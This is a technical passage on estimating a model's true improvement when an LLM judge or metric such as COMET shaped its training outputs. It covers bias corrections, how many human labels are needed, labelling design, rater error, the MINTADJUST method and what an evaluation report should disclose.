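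Error rates can also differ between models that no judge has filtered. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large to judge two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The tuned correction, with labels from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 missed the true value. The judge's verdicts barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so this estimate depended heavily on the labelled questions, which may have happened to favour Gemma.

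An option that needs fewer labels is to reuse an old correction, but only after checking it on a few labels from the new model. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose testing whether the average difference between the labels and the corrected scores is zero. In their experiment, GPT-5 supplied the labels. A correction learned on one model passed the test for three other models, including one with a different prompt, but failed for a model that was deliberately unhelpful.

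Passing such a test is weak evidence if the sample is small. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 25 has a standard error of 0.1, so a bias of 10 percentage points would usually go unnoticed. In Fiedler's mathematics results, the judge's quality didn't differ significantly between the two models, and their true accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other, but Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates still gave a significant difference of 8.9 points. When a model is trained on the judge's picks, the judge's errors are expected to change, so it is safer to collect new labels.

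### Which outputs to label

Human labelers should judge answers from the frozen trained model and the model it is compared with, using the same new prompts for both. A win rate needs only one human verdict per prompt, because each verdict compares the two models' answers.

The developer must choose the labelled prompts at random, because picking pairs with a large rise in the judge's score would exaggerate the correction. The developer can still label some kinds of output more often if the chance of choosing each output is known. The developer then weights each human-minus-judge difference by the inverse of that chance, so an output with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times as much as one certain to be labelled.

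Ameur and colleagues tested this approach on four simulated agents. Using the same pair of error rates to correct every agent's score gave biases of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs, even though the rates for the labelled sample were known exactly. Labelling a random sample of each agent's own work kept the bias below 0.3 points.

Optimizing the labelling probabilities helps only a little, so a simple random sample is good enough for most developers. In another of their simulations, labelling at a uniform rate gave a variance about 8% above the best possible. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates that concentrating labels where the judge is least reliable saves up to 13% of them when its reliability varies widely between types of output, and about 2% when it varies moderately.

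Labelers shouldn't know which model wrote each answer or what the judge decided, and the order of the two answers should vary at random. Labelers may still recognise a model by its formatting. Stripping the formatting would hide that clue, but labelers would then be judging something different from what users see.

### How many labels a given effect needs

Two numbers largely determine how many labels a developer needs. One is n*, the number that would be enough without a judge. The other is r, the correlation between human and judge verdicts on the outputs being tested. If the judge scores N outputs in total, including those that people label, Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give

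labels needed = N(1 − r²) / (N/n* − r²)

As N grows, the number of human labels needed falls toward n*(1 − r²) but never below it. For n* = 200 and r² = 0.7, a developer needs about 92 labels if the judge scores 400 outputs, about 65 if it scores 2,000, and at least 60 no matter how many it scores.

The table applies this floor to win rates, showing how many labels give an 80% chance of detecting that a win rate differs from 50% at the 5% significance level. Correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 correspond roughly to the 25% and 10% disagreement in the first example.

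| True win rate | Human labels alone | With a judge, r = 0.5 | With a judge, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | 147 | 71 |
| 55% | 785 | 589 | 283 |
| 53% | 2,180 | 1,635 | 785 |
| 52% | 4,906 | 3,679 | 1,766 |

A few hundred labels can therefore confirm a large improvement but not a lead of two or three points. For ratings on a scale, n* is about 7.85 × (standard deviation of the gain per prompt / size of the gain)². If the gain measured by the human panel has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across prompts, detecting the 0.4-point gain in the running example using human ratings alone takes about 110 prompts, or 220 ratings.

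The value of r has to come from a pilot sample of the trained model's outputs. In the example where training lowered the judge's specificity, r is 0.70 on the original model's answers and 0.45 on the trained model's. The floor therefore rises from 50% to 80% of n*, so a developer who planned from the original model would collect too few labels.

Correlated labels carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Ten prompts from one software project may all favour the same model for the same reason. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 projects. Treating the tasks as independent led to at least one false claim of a difference in 19% of runs, compared with 3.5% when the analysis grouped tasks by project. Votes from several judges on the same pair of answers aren't independent either. Hossain and colleagues found that counting each vote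 separately made a difference look significant in up to 28% of test samples where counting each pair once did not.

The developer should fix the number of labels in advance. Ameur and colleagues simulated checking a standard 95% interval after every output, up to 3,000 outputs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. They provide a wider interval, called a confidence sequence, that lets the developer stop labeling at any time.

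### When people disagree or are fooled too

If two people disagree about an answer, the developer has to define true quality. It could be the share of people who prefer the answer, the majority verdict or an expert's decision, and these definitions can give different gains.

When the target is an average over people and prompts, labelling a new prompt usually improves the estimate more than getting a second rating on an old one. Both reduce the noise from the raters, but only a new prompt also reduces the noise from the choice of prompts. The developer still needs two ratings on a small random subset of prompts to report how often people disagree.

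If an answer is objectively right or wrong, random human mistakes make the measured gain smaller than the true gain. Suppose one model is better on 60% of prompts and raters pick the wrong answer 10% of the time. The measured win rate is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, and collecting more labels won't correct it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover a judge's true error rates from imperfect labels, provided the human error rates are known and human and judge mistakes are independent given the true answer.

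Filtering can break that last condition, because the confident detail that a model learns from a judge's picks may also convince people who can't check it. In the earlier example with true accuracies of 50% and 60%, suppose raters accept 5% of the original model's wrong answers and 20% of the trained model's. The human scores are then 52.5% and 68%. Because the correction removes only the part of the judge's error that the raters don't share, the measured gain is 15.5 points instead of 10.

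Expertise, reference solutions, permission to look things up and enough time all help human raters catch convincing mistakes. For instance, the mathematicians who checked training solutions found many faults that language-model judges had missed.

If experts are too expensive to label the whole sample, they can label a random subset, and the developer can apply the basic correction a second time by adding the average expert-minus-rater difference on that subset. With 60 expert reviews and 15% disagreement, that difference is uncertain by about ±10 points, so a small subset is only enough to detect a large difference. If a program can run the code or check a calculation, its result can replace the expert's verdict.

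### MINTADJUST, a correction without new human labels

Some developers can't collect any labels. For machine translation, Pombal and colleagues propose MINTADJUST, which replaces the interfering metric's score with an estimate based on other metrics. It has three steps:

1. Collect translations from one or more systems that the interfering metric did not influence, and score them with that metric and several others.
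2. Train a model to predict the interfering metric's score for each translation from the other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
3. Score the translations under evaluation with the other metrics and use the predicted score in place of the interfering metric's own.

If COMET picked a translation because of an error that the other metrics don't share, their scores will be ordinary and so will the prediction.

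Pombal and colleagues tested this on the WMT24 data, where a version of Tower-v2 had used COMET to choose its translations. They trained the random forest on translations Tower-v2 produced by greedy decoding, then used soft pairwise accuracy to compare each method's rankings with human judgments across 11 language pairs. This measure is 1 when a metric ranks every pair of systems as people do and with the same statistical confidence. The last column covers only comparisons between Tower-v2 and three strong systems: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

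| Method | All comparisons with Tower-v2 | Comparisons with strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, the interfering metric | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX alone | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| AutoRank, an average of metrics | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| AutoRank, averaged for each translation | 0.819 | 0.676 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MINTADJUST did best, but its lead over the uncorrected metric was tiny. Switching to a single different metric did slightly worse than keeping COMET. Accuracy rose to 0.866 when the inputs were limited to metrics that use a reference translation and the training data came from all the other systems. This version was the best of 18 scored against the same human judgments, so luck may explain part of the improvement.

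The method depends on the quality of its input metrics. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that interference also distorts metrics related to the interfering one, and they hope that combining many metrics will reduce the bias. If all the metrics give the same habit too high a score, the prediction will also be too high. Using only metrics that compare words or characters avoids most of that risk, but it lowered accuracy to between 0.60 and 0.65.

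Even with clean inputs, MINTADJUST estimates what the COMET score would have been without interference, and that score still includes COMET's ordinary errors. The test involved choosing outputs with a metric, not training on filtered data. MINTADJUST may help a developer rank systems, but it can't replace human labels for estimating a true gain.

### What a report should disclose

Fiedler gives a checklist for evaluations that use a judge. Combined with what matters when a grader has also filtered the training data, it suggests that a report should state:

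1. The record of influence, with every grader's name, version and role.
2. What the headline number measures, such as accuracy or win rate, and whether it describes the model's first answer or the best of several.
3. The raw and corrected gains, the method of correction, and an interval that includes the uncertainty from both the labels and the judge's scores.
4. How many outputs people labelled, which models wrote them, how the developer chose them, and whether the models were already frozen.
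5. Who the raters were, what they could see and look up, and how often they disagreed.
6. The judge's error rates on each model separately, with intervals. An overall agreement rate isn't enough, because Dorner and colleagues show that 90% agreement is compatible with a bias of up to 10 points in either direction.
7. How many models, checkpoints and settings the developer compared, and whether the human labels influenced the choice.

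If the judge is poor, or its error rates clearly differ between the two models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the best result.
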